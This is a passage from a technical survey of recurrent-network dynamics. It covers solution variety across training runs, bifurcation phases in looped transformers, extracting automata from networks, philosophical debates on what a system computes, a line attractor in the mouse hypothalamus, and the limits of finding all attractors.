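Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, began with a task that prescribes much less than the three-bit memory, which specifies the output at every step. A network of two units starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) ten units of time later. The task doesn't restrict the path it takes between those states or what it does afterwards.

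They trained 10,000 of these networks from random weights and found qualitatively different solutions. One network settles at a stable fixed point near the target. Another enters a limit cycle that runs close to the target. A third passes through the target once and then decays to zero, so it has no attractor at the target.

They then trained 400 standard RNNs on each of three larger tasks. In one, the networks had to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a variable delay. Some networks held the first pulse's size at slow points and others in limit cycles, and both kinds did well on the training data. In another task, the networks had to reproduce the interval between two pulses. One network used the same stretch of phase space to time both intervals, while another moved to a separate region after the second pulse.

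These networks behaved alike only on inputs similar to those in training. When the second pulse came later than it ever had in training, the network that reused its trajectory responded before the pulse arrived. With longer delays and larger pulses, the comparison network with limit cycles produced an oscillating output. Turner and colleagues therefore attribute their disagreement with the universality study partly to the tasks and partly to their use of unfamiliar inputs. Still, most of the 400 interval-reproducing networks fell into four types.

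Other studies report variation between training runs, although not always in the attractors. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) found that only some networks stored information in the phase of an oscillation. Cecilia Jarne found that networks trained on the same temporal task can have different distributions of eigenvalues. Jarne's result is weaker evidence of different attractors, because conjugate systems can have different eigenvalues, as in the example of multiplying by 0.5 and by 0.8.

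In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, 20 networks of 100 units learned to switch their average activity between four frequency bands. Training rewarded only the share of power in the right band and left the rest free. The networks switched rhythms in three ways:

- A different group of units became active.
- The average activity shifted and moved the state near a different unstable fixed point.
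- The units kept oscillating, but their phases changed so that some frequencies cancelled out in the average.

The mechanism used for a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run, but in every run the slowest rhythm had its own population of units. Two of these networks might well have the same rhythms as attractors and still switch between them differently.

### Sameness that comes from training

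If many networks reach the same solution, the task may require it or the training method may favour it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested this on context-dependent integration. They trained 40 standard networks, with ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales, and all formed the usual line attractors.

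Next they trained a new network on the same task, with a penalty that increased the better a linear formula could predict the first network's activity from the new network's. The penalty excluded the part of the activity that drives the output, because two networks that solve the task must match in that part.

The new network also solved the task, but its activity oscillated. Its fixed points were unstable, and it did not use them directly to store the sum. The same procedure produced a three-bit memory without fixed-point attractors. Some of the alternative networks performed better than the standard ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. So neither task requires the familiar attractors, at least for trials of limited length. The agreement among standard networks must therefore come largely from how researchers train them.

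*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) explains part of this preference. It considers a linear network that receives a pulse and must output the pulse's size after a delay $\tau$. If the weights must be as small as possible and the delay is long enough, the best network holds the value in one persistent direction, much like a line attractor. The paper also shows that gradient descent from small initial weights finds an aligned solution of this kind without any explicit penalty.

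Minimising squared activity, summed over time, instead of weights leads to a different solution. For a pulse of size 1, this sum is at least $e\tau$, or about $2.7\tau$, for a single decaying unit. A long feedforward chain of $N$ units can reduce it to about $\pi\tau/N$, which is $0.03\tau$ for 100 units, because the signal stays small until just before the readout. Such a chain needs large weights and is sensitive to noise, so pressure to resist noise limits how far a network can reduce its activity this way.

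This bears on the universality study, in which every network had some penalty on large weights. It also shows a risk in comparing recordings. In networks optimised for low activity, the directions with the most variance were not the ones that most influenced the output. Ostrow and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions when they compared the three-bit memories. That was probably harmless for those networks, but in a chain-like network it could remove the mechanism from the comparison.

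### Equal accuracy, different bifurcations

In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) found this kind of variety among small looped transformers without adding a penalty to produce it. Each model has a state of 16 numbers and receives evidence $h$, a single number whose sign it must report. In some trials the evidence disappears partway through, so the model has to hold its decision. Kim trained fifteen models, using three random initialisations at each of five frequencies of these memory trials. All reached an accuracy of 1.000 on new examples.

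He then asked what happens to a stored decision when the evidence increasingly favours the opposite one. At one frequency of memory trials he trained ten initialisations, again all with perfect accuracy, and found four outcomes, which he calls phases:

| Phase | What happens to the disfavoured decision | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | Its fixed point meets a saddle and both vanish | 5 |
| Neimark–Sacker | Its fixed point remains but becomes unstable, and the state circles nearby | 1 |
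| Rigid | Its fixed point stays stable at every strength of evidence tested | 1 |
| Monostable | There is no second stable decision to lose | 3 |

The one-bit memory's bifurcation at an input of about 0.53 is a fold, in which one real eigenvalue of the Jacobian rises to 1. In a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches magnitude 1, so deviations stop shrinking but keep rotating.

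The initialisation affected a model's phase more than the training task did. Models with different initialisations fell into different phases at every frequency of memory trials. Changing the frequency while keeping the initialisation fixed changed the phase only twice. Eight of the ten models had reached their final phase by 250 training steps, although the loss later fell by a further factor of 4 to 24.

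### Predicting how long a decision takes

In the fold phase, a short calculation predicts how many passes through the loop a decision needs. Near the fold, deviations in all directions but one die out quickly. Let $u$ be the position along the remaining direction, measured from the point where the fixed point and the saddle merge, and let $\varepsilon$ be the amount of evidence beyond the fold. One pass then gives approximately

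$$u(t+1) = u(t) + g\varepsilon + c\,u(t)^2.$$

The numbers $g$ and $c$ come from derivatives of the trained model's update rule at that point. $g$ measures how strongly the evidence pushes the state, and $c$ measures the curvature.

At a distance $\varepsilon$ below the fold, the stable state lies at $u = -\sqrt{g\varepsilon/c}$, where a deviation shrinks at each pass by the factor

$$\lambda = 1 - 2\sqrt{gc\,\varepsilon}.$$

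At the same distance above the fold, only a ghost of the fixed point remains. Starting from $u = 0$, the state needs about

$$\tau = \int_0^\infty \frac{du}{g\varepsilon + cu^2} = \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt{gc\,\varepsilon}}$$

passes to get away. A problem four times closer to the fold therefore takes twice as long.

We can check the formula on the one-bit memory, where $g = 0.5$ and $c = 1.41$ at the fold. For an input of 0.55, the formula predicts 14.3 steps from $x = -0.707$, and the unit takes 15 to become positive.

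Multiplying the two results gives $\tau(1 - \lambda) = \pi$, whatever the values of $g$ and $c$. Across seven fold-phase models, Kim measured a product of 3.146 ± 0.017. This confirms the form of the law but doesn't test the local derivatives, because they cancel. A separate comparison tested them by dividing the measured passage time by the time calculated from the derivatives, which gave 1.006 ± 0.026.

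The law also describes a collection of problems. If their distances from the fold are spread evenly near zero, the fraction still unsolved after $N$ passes falls as $1/N^2$, so doubling the passes cuts that fraction to a quarter. Kim checked this on 84,000 problems. At a number of passes where the formula predicts 1% unsolved, the seven models left between 0.70% and 1.10% unsolved.

The Neimark–Sacker model does not follow this law. Its fixed point becomes unstable at $h = 0.0386$, where the state circles once in about 42 passes. From there up to about $h = 0.050$, the state keeps circling and does not reach the other decision, even after 250,000 passes. Above about $h = 0.050$, it escapes. Given more passes, the fold model would eventually reach the favoured decision, but the Neimark–Sacker model would keep circling if the evidence were between these two values. Kim examined escape in only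 one Neimark–Sacker model.

### How the two sides fit together

Kim argues that his result is consistent with universality because networks can share the structure of their dynamics within a phase even if the task doesn't determine the phase.

The methods of the universality study support this reading. For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points with no input. Kim's fold, Neimark–Sacker and rigid models all have two stable decisions when the evidence is weak, so their graphs of fixed points might look the same at that stage, even though the models differ in what happens as the input grows. The monostable models would look different even without evidence, but a comparison that discards networks with an unusual number of fixed points could miss them.

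A task seems to narrow the solutions more when it specifies the output at many moments and for many inputs. The two-unit task specifies the output at one moment and allows almost any solution, while standard networks trained on the three-bit memory task develop the same eight attractors. Pressure toward small weights narrows the solutions further. Architecture mostly changes the shape of the activity and the number of slow directions. Initialisation made no difference to the type of solution in 40 integration networks but often determined the phase in Kim's models, so its effect is harder to predict. These studies used different tasks and criteria for sameness, so they don't show which factor matters most.

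Results from one trained network therefore may not apply to another, even if both have the same architecture, training data and accuracy. For example, Hannagan's account of the Continuous Thought Machine might not hold for a copy trained from a different seed. Training several copies gives only a rough idea of how common each solution is. Finding a fold in five of ten models is compatible with a true share from 19% to 81% (95% confidence interval).

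Each network needs its own analysis, but a partial check may sometimes be enough. Kim set aside one eigenvalue that the architecture fixes and examined the leading one among the rest. All of Kim's bistable models in which this eigenvalue was real at rest were in the fold phase. Some fold models had a complex leading eigenvalue at rest, so a complex one does not rule out a fold. Kim presents a real leading eigenvalue as a candidate test for the fold phase that still needs checking on other models.

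## Does a full picture of the dynamics say what is being computed?

Someone who knew every trajectory of a network, from every starting state and under every input, might still be unable to say what it computes, because systems with identical dynamics can compute different things. Networks can also behave alike and have different attractors.

### One cycle, two readings

The two-unit network that cycles through four states is small enough to know completely:

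| Step | State | First unit | Product of the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

If the readout is the first unit, the output repeats every four steps. If the readout is the product, the output repeats every two steps and indicates whether the number of steps so far is even or odd. Studying the cycle more closely won't show which of these outputs the network is meant to produce.

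A trained network comes with a readout, which partly answers what the network computes. Many readouts apply a threshold to a weighted sum of the units. These cannot compute the product, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the other two states. But a group of units inside a larger network has no labelled readout. Several later parts of the network may use its state in different ways, and researchers have to find out how.

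The dynamics do rule out some descriptions. Suppose we describe the cycle as a two-state machine, with each state standing for a pair of the original four. Pairing the states by the product of their two values works, because each pair always leads to the other. Pairing them by the first unit's value fails, because (1, 1) leads to a state in the same pair and (1, −1) leads to one in the other pair. The first unit can still serve as an output, but its current value alone doesn't determine its next value.

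### Fool's gold

In the early 1990s, several groups tried to simplify trained recurrent networks by dividing phase space into regions and treating each region as one state of a *finite automaton*, a machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each input symbol. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argued that the resulting automata can be illusory.

One problem is that the regions group states by distance. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and nearby states may not. Kolen ran a chaotic network of three units from 1,000 starting points within 0.01 of each other. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the attractor.

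The doubling map, $x(t+1) = 2x(t) \bmod 1$, shows how this affects an extracted automaton. Suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into thirds and treat each third as a state. In the first third, 0.1 moves to 0.2, which stays in that third, but 0.2 moves to 0.4, which is in the second. Each of the other thirds also leads to two different thirds. The extracted machine's transitions therefore look random, even though the map is deterministic. Smaller regions split in the same way.

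The choice of regions can change what kind of machine the system seems to be. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (Kolen and Pollack, 1993), a point moves around a circle at a steady speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). If the point turns 30° between readings, the record alternates between six r's and six l's. At 10°, the runs are eighteen long. If the angle doesn't divide 180° evenly, the two runs differ in length by at most one.

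The pooled records from all possible speeds contain runs of $n$ r's followed by about $n$ l's, for every $n$. No finite automaton can recognise this pattern, because it would have to remember arbitrarily large values of $n$. Describing it takes a *context-free* grammar, which is more powerful. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the point moves as before, but the records have three runs of nearly equal length. Describing those takes a *context-sensitive* grammar, which is more powerful still. Kolen and Pollack conclude that a physical system's complexity class depends on how an observer measures its dynamics as well as on the dynamics themselves, so it is not a property of the system alone.

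In the example, the record at 30° per reading repeats, so a finite automaton can produce it. The higher classes appear only when the observer combines many speeds, or watches one system whose speed keeps drifting, and cuts the record into "sentences". Anyone who knows the angle and speed can work out both records. So the full dynamics are enough to derive either description, but they give no reason to prefer one over the other.

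### Letting the readout define the states

For a network trained to accept or reject strings of symbols, the readout supplies such a reason. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used it to decide which states to tell apart. Their method builds on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

1. Run the network on many strings and record which ones it accepts. Two beginnings of a string count as the same state unless some continuation makes the network accept one and reject the other.
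2. Build the smallest automaton that fits these results.
3. Build a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's phase space into regions, starting with a single region.
4. Look for a string on which the two automata disagree, and run the network on it. If the automaton from L\* is wrong, return to step 1 with this string as a counterexample. If the rough one is wrong, split one of its regions and compare again.

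The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out. Agreement doesn't prove that either of them matches the network.

On seven standard test languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. In a larger test of 54 networks trained on random languages, it recovered the exact target language 36 times. An older method, which cuts every axis of phase space into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for networks trained on ten-state languages and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

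The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction failed on this network, reaching 134 states with nearly random accuracy before it ran out of time.

This approach addresses Kolen's point about distance because it separates states by their future outputs. It doesn't settle which class of machine to use, because L\* can return only finite automata. For networks trained on balanced parentheses, a context-free language, each counterexample produced an automaton that could handle one more level of nesting, up to eight. This result doesn't show whether the networks have a fixed limit or a general way of counting.

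The smallest automaton also depends only on which strings the network accepts. The one-bit memory and its version with the reversed weight would yield the same automaton, although one rests and the other alternates. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) stays closer to the mechanism by merging two input sequences only if they leave the network in the same internal state. The resulting automaton can have redundant states, because different internal states may give identical outputs forever.

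Other work changes how the automaton is built. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from example strings and merge states, and report faithful automata for every language in the same standard benchmark. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite sets of input symbols.

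An automaton extracted from internal states may reflect the data more than anything the network learned. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four hidden states. He sorted the transformers' internal activity into four clusters, counted the transitions between clusters, and compared them with the model's true transition probabilities. He then did the same with untrained transformers and with random labels. The table gives the mismatch, which is zero for a perfect match:

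| How well the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained | Untrained | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

When the symbols reveal the state well, an untrained transformer gives almost the same machine as a trained one. In the same condition, X ran a more informative test by replacing the trained model's activity at one position with the average activity of a chosen cluster. This reduced the mismatch between the model's prediction and the correct prediction for the cluster's corresponding hidden state from 0.785 to 0.323, while inserting the wrong cluster's average raised it to 0.938. The later part of the model therefore responds to the clusters roughly as the hidden states would require.

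### Is a rock running the same program?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that the freedom to choose an interpretation extends much further. Putnam argued in 1988 that every open physical system can count as an implementation of any finite automaton. Searle argued in 1990 that the wall behind him must be running the word processor WordStar, given the right choice of which parts of the wall to interpret.

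In Putnam's construction, a rock passes through four slightly different microscopic states, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, over four minutes. If A is defined as "$p$ or $r$" and B as "$q$ or $s$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, so it counts as an automaton that alternates between A and B. Other definitions would give any other sequence of four states. The same method works for any trajectory that never repeats a state, including a neural network's, so the trajectory would count as a run of every program that takes the same number of steps.

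David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an automaton's table also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. The definitions of A and B cover only the four states that the rock passed through. If the rock had been slightly warmer, its state would have had no label. A real implementation must make the right transition from every state and for every input, including those that never occur. Chalmers found this condition too weak for automata without inputs, since any object with a reliable clock and a dial can meet it. He therefore also required the automaton's states to have parts that correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

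Researchers can easily test a network in software against the condition about other circumstances, because they can start it in any state and give it any input. But more than one reading can meet the condition. In the four-state cycle, both readings hold from every starting state. Logic gates have the same ambiguity. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high means "true" and OR if high means "false", and both descriptions are right for every possible input.

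Two later accounts place the missing information outside the dynamics. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to transform certain states according to a rule that depends only on the differences between those states, not on what they are made of. A rock has no such function. A trained network has one because people trained it and use it for a task, but its trajectories don't show that people did either.

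Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) argue in *When does a physical system compute?* that a system computes only when someone uses it to compute. The user must encode a problem in the system's state, let the system run and decode the result, and must already understand the system well enough to trust the answer. Searle's wall fails this test because one would have to run WordStar on a real computer first to know which parts of the wall to match to it.

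This objection to the wall also applies to interpreting networks. A mapping from states to meanings is weak evidence of what a network computes if a researcher adjusts it until it fits one set of recordings, but it is stronger evidence if the researcher fixes it first and it then holds for new inputs.

### A chip with every transistor on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system with completely known dynamics, a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. They used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as "behaviors". Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results.

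They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding bits, that a particular game may or may not need when it starts, but a naive analysis might have identified a "Donkey Kong transistor".

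An earlier analysis of the wiring diagram had identified groups of transistors that store data, mostly invert signals or control certain registers, the chip's small memory cells. These groups correspond to real roles, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor. But they don't show the cycle by which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

For the spectral analysis, Jonas and Kording summed the switching activity in each region of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of nearby neurons. The regions had distinct rhythms. Apart from the clock signal, which coordinates the whole chip, these rhythms were by-products of local processing and did not carry information between regions. A clear peak in a neural network's spectrum could likewise be mistaken for a signal that carries information.

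The argument was not entirely new. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had imagined a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged with a hammer and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that an audience of neuroscientists was divided over the work, and that some said they had had the same idea years before. An essay quoted in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* (2016) treated the study as a reason to rethink the aims of cognitive neuroscience.

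One objection to the experiments is that a game uses most of the processor at once, and that short programs using one operation each would have been a better test. Jonas and Kording partly concede this. They say that removing transistors could have been more informative if they had been able to isolate a single function, but that isolating one is just as hard in a brain. It is often much easier in a software network, so their negative result applies less directly there.

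The study also shows that a complete description can be at the wrong level. The chip is a finite automaton, but a single eight-bit register has 256 states, and two together have 65,536. A full list of states and transitions would be accurate but useless. Engineers instead describe a few parts and how they interact, but a record of the dynamics doesn't show how to divide the chip into parts.

### Answers that come before the network settles

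A processor playing a game never settles, and many neural networks also produce their answers while their state is still changing. A list of attractors can therefore leave out the computation entirely. In the intent-detection networks, for example, seven answers shared as few as three attractors.

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages using transient motion. To see how this can work, suppose a system with one variable must check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It starts at $x = 1$, halves $x$ for every a and doubles it for every b. After three a's the state is 0.125, and after three b's it is back at 1, which signals that the numbers match.

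While the a's arrive, the system has an attractor at zero, and the state's remaining distance from zero stores the count. If the state reached zero, the count would be lost, because doubling zero gives zero. Precision limits this kind of memory, since the state is about 0.001 after ten a's, and noise of that size would make the count unreliable. Within that limit, the mechanism handles every length in the same way, while an automaton extracted from it would need a separate state for each count.

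Herbert Jaeger and, independently, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues developed *reservoir computing* around 2001. It relies on transients by design. The recurrent network has fixed, usually random weights, and training changes only the readout. The designer usually scales the weights so that the effects of old inputs fade. Without input, the network then always returns to the same resting state, and this attractor gives no information about the task.

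A chain of three units can serve as a tiny reservoir. The first unit takes the current input, and each of the others copies the unit before it, so the chain always holds the last three inputs. Without input, every unit returns to zero within three steps. With these same dynamics, a readout that averages the units smooths the signal, and one that subtracts the second unit from the first detects changes.

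A useful description of these systems covers how the state depends on recent inputs and which of the resulting differences in state the readout uses. It may include temporary growth, as in non-normal networks, because this can raise a fading signal above the noise. The full set of trajectories contains the dependence on inputs, but the attractors alone do not, and the readout has to be specified separately.

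### Testing a line attractor in the hypothalamus

An interpretation gains support when it predicts how the system will respond to a disturbance. Park and Rusch, for example, predicted how removing an oscillation would affect a looped reasoner. Such predictions are needed more for brains, where several mechanisms can fit the same recordings. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) note that slowly rising activity before a movement could come from a state moving along a continuous attractor or from one decaying to a discrete attractor.

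*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model to neural recordings from male mice and found that the model had a line attractor. Position along the line tracked the intensity of aggressive behavior. The recordings could not show whether these neurons sustained the activity themselves or followed a slow input from elsewhere.

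Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating individual neurons with light. The technique requires the mouse's head to be fixed, which prevents it from fighting. However, the same region is also active when a mouse watches other mice fight, and about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same during fighting and watching.

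They recorded each mouse as it watched a fight and fitted a model to the activity. The model had a slow dimension along the line attractor and a fast dimension at right angles to it. They then took the other mice away, which removed the sight of the fight as an input, and stimulated five neurons at a time with two-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart. The model made a different prediction for each dimension:

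| Neurons stimulated | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five that contribute most to the slow dimension (8 mice) | The pulses add up | Activity rose with successive pulses and stayed above its starting level between them |
| Five that contribute most to the fast dimension (7 mice) | Each pulse fades | Activity returned close to its starting level after each pulse |

The sum stopped growing after the third pulse, so the line has a limited length. In another test, the state was first moved along the line and then pushed off it using the fast neurons. It returned to its new position on the line rather than its original one, as expected if many points on the line attract nearby states. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contribute to neither dimension did not move the state along either one.

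These results make it unlikely that the neurons were only following an outside input, but persistence could still be a property of each stimulated cell. To test this, Vinograd and colleagues looked at slow-dimension neurons that the light had not targeted, excluding any within 50 micrometres of a target. The activity of these neurons also added up over the pulses, which suggests that connections between neurons contribute to the persistence. The strength of this influence accounted for 87% of the variation between mice in how slowly activity had decayed while they watched the fight, although the sample was small, at eight mice.

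The team's simulations reproduced the measured decay times (roughly 50 to 200 seconds) only when signals between neurons lasted about 20 seconds, far longer than ordinary fast transmission. Such slow signals would themselves make activity outlast a pulse, so the 20 seconds of persistent activity is weaker evidence of a finely balanced feedback loop than it would be in a network of fast neurons.

Other experiments support the general picture. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that after a brief inhibition, neural activity in female mice returned to the nearest point on the line attractor. A model fitted only to undisturbed activity predicted the path back. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* describes a similar test in a brain region that tracks rewards, though the 1,078 neurons came from only two mice.

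The stimulation in male mice tested the dynamics of the neural activity, but not what it represents. It caused no obvious change in the head-fixed mice's behavior, so the evidence that the line encodes aggression is still only correlational. Earlier work had provoked attacks by reactivating neurons in this region that respond to watching a fight, but those may not be the neurons that form the line attractor. A direct test would move the state along the line in a mouse that is free to fight and check whether its aggression increases by the predicted amount.

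## Can all the attractors of a trained network be found?

No method can find every attractor of every recurrent network. For some small or specially built networks, researchers can prove that a list of attractors is complete. For most others, they start the network from many states and record where it ends up. This limits the share of such starting states that could lead to an undiscovered attractor, but it doesn't prove that no others exist.

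### Questions that no algorithm can answer

The general obstacle is that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved this in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

A Turing machine has unlimited memory, so the network has to fit unlimited information into a few units. One way is to store a stack of $n$ identical items as the number $1 - 2^{-n}$, so stacks of 0, 1, 2 and 3 items are stored as 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The network adds an item by replacing $x$ with $(x+1)/2$ and removes one by replacing $x$ with $2x - 1$. Three such stacks and some control units can simulate any Turing machine.

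Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose a network simulates a program, and all its units go to zero and stay there once the program halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether a given starting state leads to that fixed point could also determine whether the program halts. So no algorithm can determine, for all such networks, whether a given starting state leads to the fixed point.

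Much simpler systems raise the same problem. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a theoretical pinball-like machine with a single moving part, which Cris Moore designed in 1990. Moore showed that a particle moving in three dimensions can be equivalent to a Turing machine, and that almost any question about its long-run motion is then undecidable. Even knowing the starting state exactly doesn't help, whereas prediction in a chaotic system fails because nobody knows that state exactly.

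Even when a fixed point is known, an algorithm may not be able to determine its basin or stability. *Robust Non-Computability of Dynamical Systems and Computability of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Graça and Zhong, 2024) constructs a smooth system with a computable stable fixed point whose basin no algorithm can compute, even after small changes to the system. The preprint *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide the stability of a fixed point for every system with polynomial equations. Korda verified this theorem with the proof-checking software Lean, but not the further claim that it holds even for systems with five variables. The difficulty in deciding stability lies in borderline cases, where an eigenvalue indicates neither growth nor decay. A perfect line attractor also has such an eigenvalue.

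These proofs construct systems that contain a computer. They don't show that any particular trained network is undecidable.

### Finite, but too many states to check

*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that Siegelmann and Sontag's result assumes arbitrary precision and unlimited time. Real computers round, so in standard 32-bit arithmetic the stack's value becomes exactly 1 when it receives its 25th item. Removing an item then has no effect, because $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$.

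With finite precision, the network has a finite number of states, so every trajectory must eventually repeat one. This makes the question decidable, since an algorithm could find every attractor by following each state until it repeats. But a network of 100 units with 32 bits each has $2^{3200}$ states, or about $10^{963}$, which is far too many to follow this way.

There is probably no faster method that works for every network. In 1989, Patrik Floréen and Pekka Orponen proved that counting the stable states of a Hopfield network is #P-complete and that computing the size of a basin is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for either problem would therefore lead to fast algorithms for many others, such as scheduling, for which none is known. In 1993 they showed that it is hard even to approximate how many units one can flip in a stored pattern before the network may fail to restore it. These results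 concern the worst case, and they hold even though a Hopfield network's energy function guarantees that every trajectory settles.

Random networks show how fast the number of fixed points can grow. Suppose that each of $N$ units takes the value 1 or −1. It receives random input from the others, with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.1 times its own value. In any given state, a unit keeps its value with probability 0.54. If all the weights are independent, the average number of fixed points is

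$$2^N \times 0.5398^N \approx 1.0797^N,$$

which is about 2,100 for 100 units and $10^{33}$ for 1,000. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, derives the number for large networks of this kind and finds that many of the fixed points are hard to reach. Dense clusters of them appear once the self-connection is strong enough, but a simple update rule reaches these only above a second threshold, which depends on the size of the network. Running the network forward could therefore miss nearly all of its fixed points.

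*How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space* (Wang and Huang, 2024) studies random networks with graded values. When the weights are weak, every trajectory decays to zero. Above a critical strength, the activity becomes chaotic and the number of unstable fixed points rises sharply. Earlier work cited in the paper found that these points and the trajectories lie at different distances from zero. A search that starts from visited states may therefore start too far from these points and miss them, though they are not attractors.

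Training can leave far fewer fixed points, such as the 26 that Sussillo and Barak found in their network of 1,000 units. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that looped models that receive their input only at the start have isolated fixed points for almost all weights. If normalisation also keeps the state within a bounded region, there are finitely many. The proof gives no upper limit on their number and doesn't cover cycles or chaotic attractors.

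### What random starts can rule out

Suppose that unknown attractors draw in a share $p$ of all starting states. The chance that $n$ independent random starts all miss them is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all $n$ starts lead to known attractors, then with 95% confidence at most about $3/n$ of all possible starts lead to unknown ones. The bound depends only on $n$, so it is the same for 10 units and 10,000.

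Hannagan's 3,456 restarts of the Continuous Thought Machine all reached the known fixed points. They covered 64 images at three steps each, which makes 192 different maps with 18 restarts apiece. If the restarts were independent, an undiscovered basin could hold at most about 0.09% of the starts, averaged over these maps. For any single map, 18 restarts cannot rule out a second basin with up to 15% of the starts.

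The restarts also provide no evidence about maps outside the sample. Hannagan restarted the model at steps 8, 24 and 40, but the 17 maps that had failed to settle in the main experiment came from steps 4, 44 and 48.

The bound depends just as much on how the researcher chooses the starting states. With a constant input of 0.5, every state below −0.585 leads to the one-bit memory's lower attractor. If the starts are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 21% of them fall in this basin. If they follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 0.2% do, so a few hundred starts could easily miss the attractor. With an input of 0.6, the lower attractor doesn't exist, so no number of starts would reveal it.

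A basin can also span most of the range along every axis and still fill a tiny share of the volume. A basin that covers 90% of the range of each of 100 units fills $0.9^{100}$ of the volume, or about 0.003%. A researcher would need about 113,000 starting points, drawn uniformly at random, for a 95% chance of landing in it at least once.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear stability paradigm*, turned this dependence on starting points into a measure. An attractor's *basin stability* is the probability that the system ends up there after a random disturbance, drawn from a distribution that the researcher specifies. It covers large disturbances, whereas eigenvalues describe recovery from very small ones. The researcher estimates it by simulating many disturbances and calculating the fraction that lead to the attractor. For a true value of 21%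 and 1,000 simulations, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, regardless of the network's size. The method works well for measuring known attractors, but it can miss attractors that are very rarely reached.

### Attractors that no fixed point leads to

One way to look for a network's attractors is to find its fixed points, start the network close to each one, and see where it goes. This finds many cycles and chaotic attractors, because trajectories often reach them from an unstable fixed point nearby. It can't find the attractors that Gennady Leonov and Nikolay Kuznetsov call *hidden*, whose basins don't overlap a small neighborhood of any fixed point.

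Take a state that circles the origin at a steady speed while its distance $r$ from the origin follows

$$\dot r = r(r-1)(2-r).$$

The search for fixed points finds the only one, the origin, and the eigenvalues correctly show that it is stable. Trajectories that start near it spiral inward, but any that start with $r$ above 1 end up on a limit cycle at $r = 2$, which neither result reveals. Random starts over a wider area would find the cycle at once, so a hidden attractor needn't have a small basin.

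Hidden attractors also occur in neural models. In 2017, Marius-F. Danca and Kuznetsov reported hidden chaotic attractors in a Hopfield-type network of three neurons, alongside two stable cycles.

### Proving that there is only one

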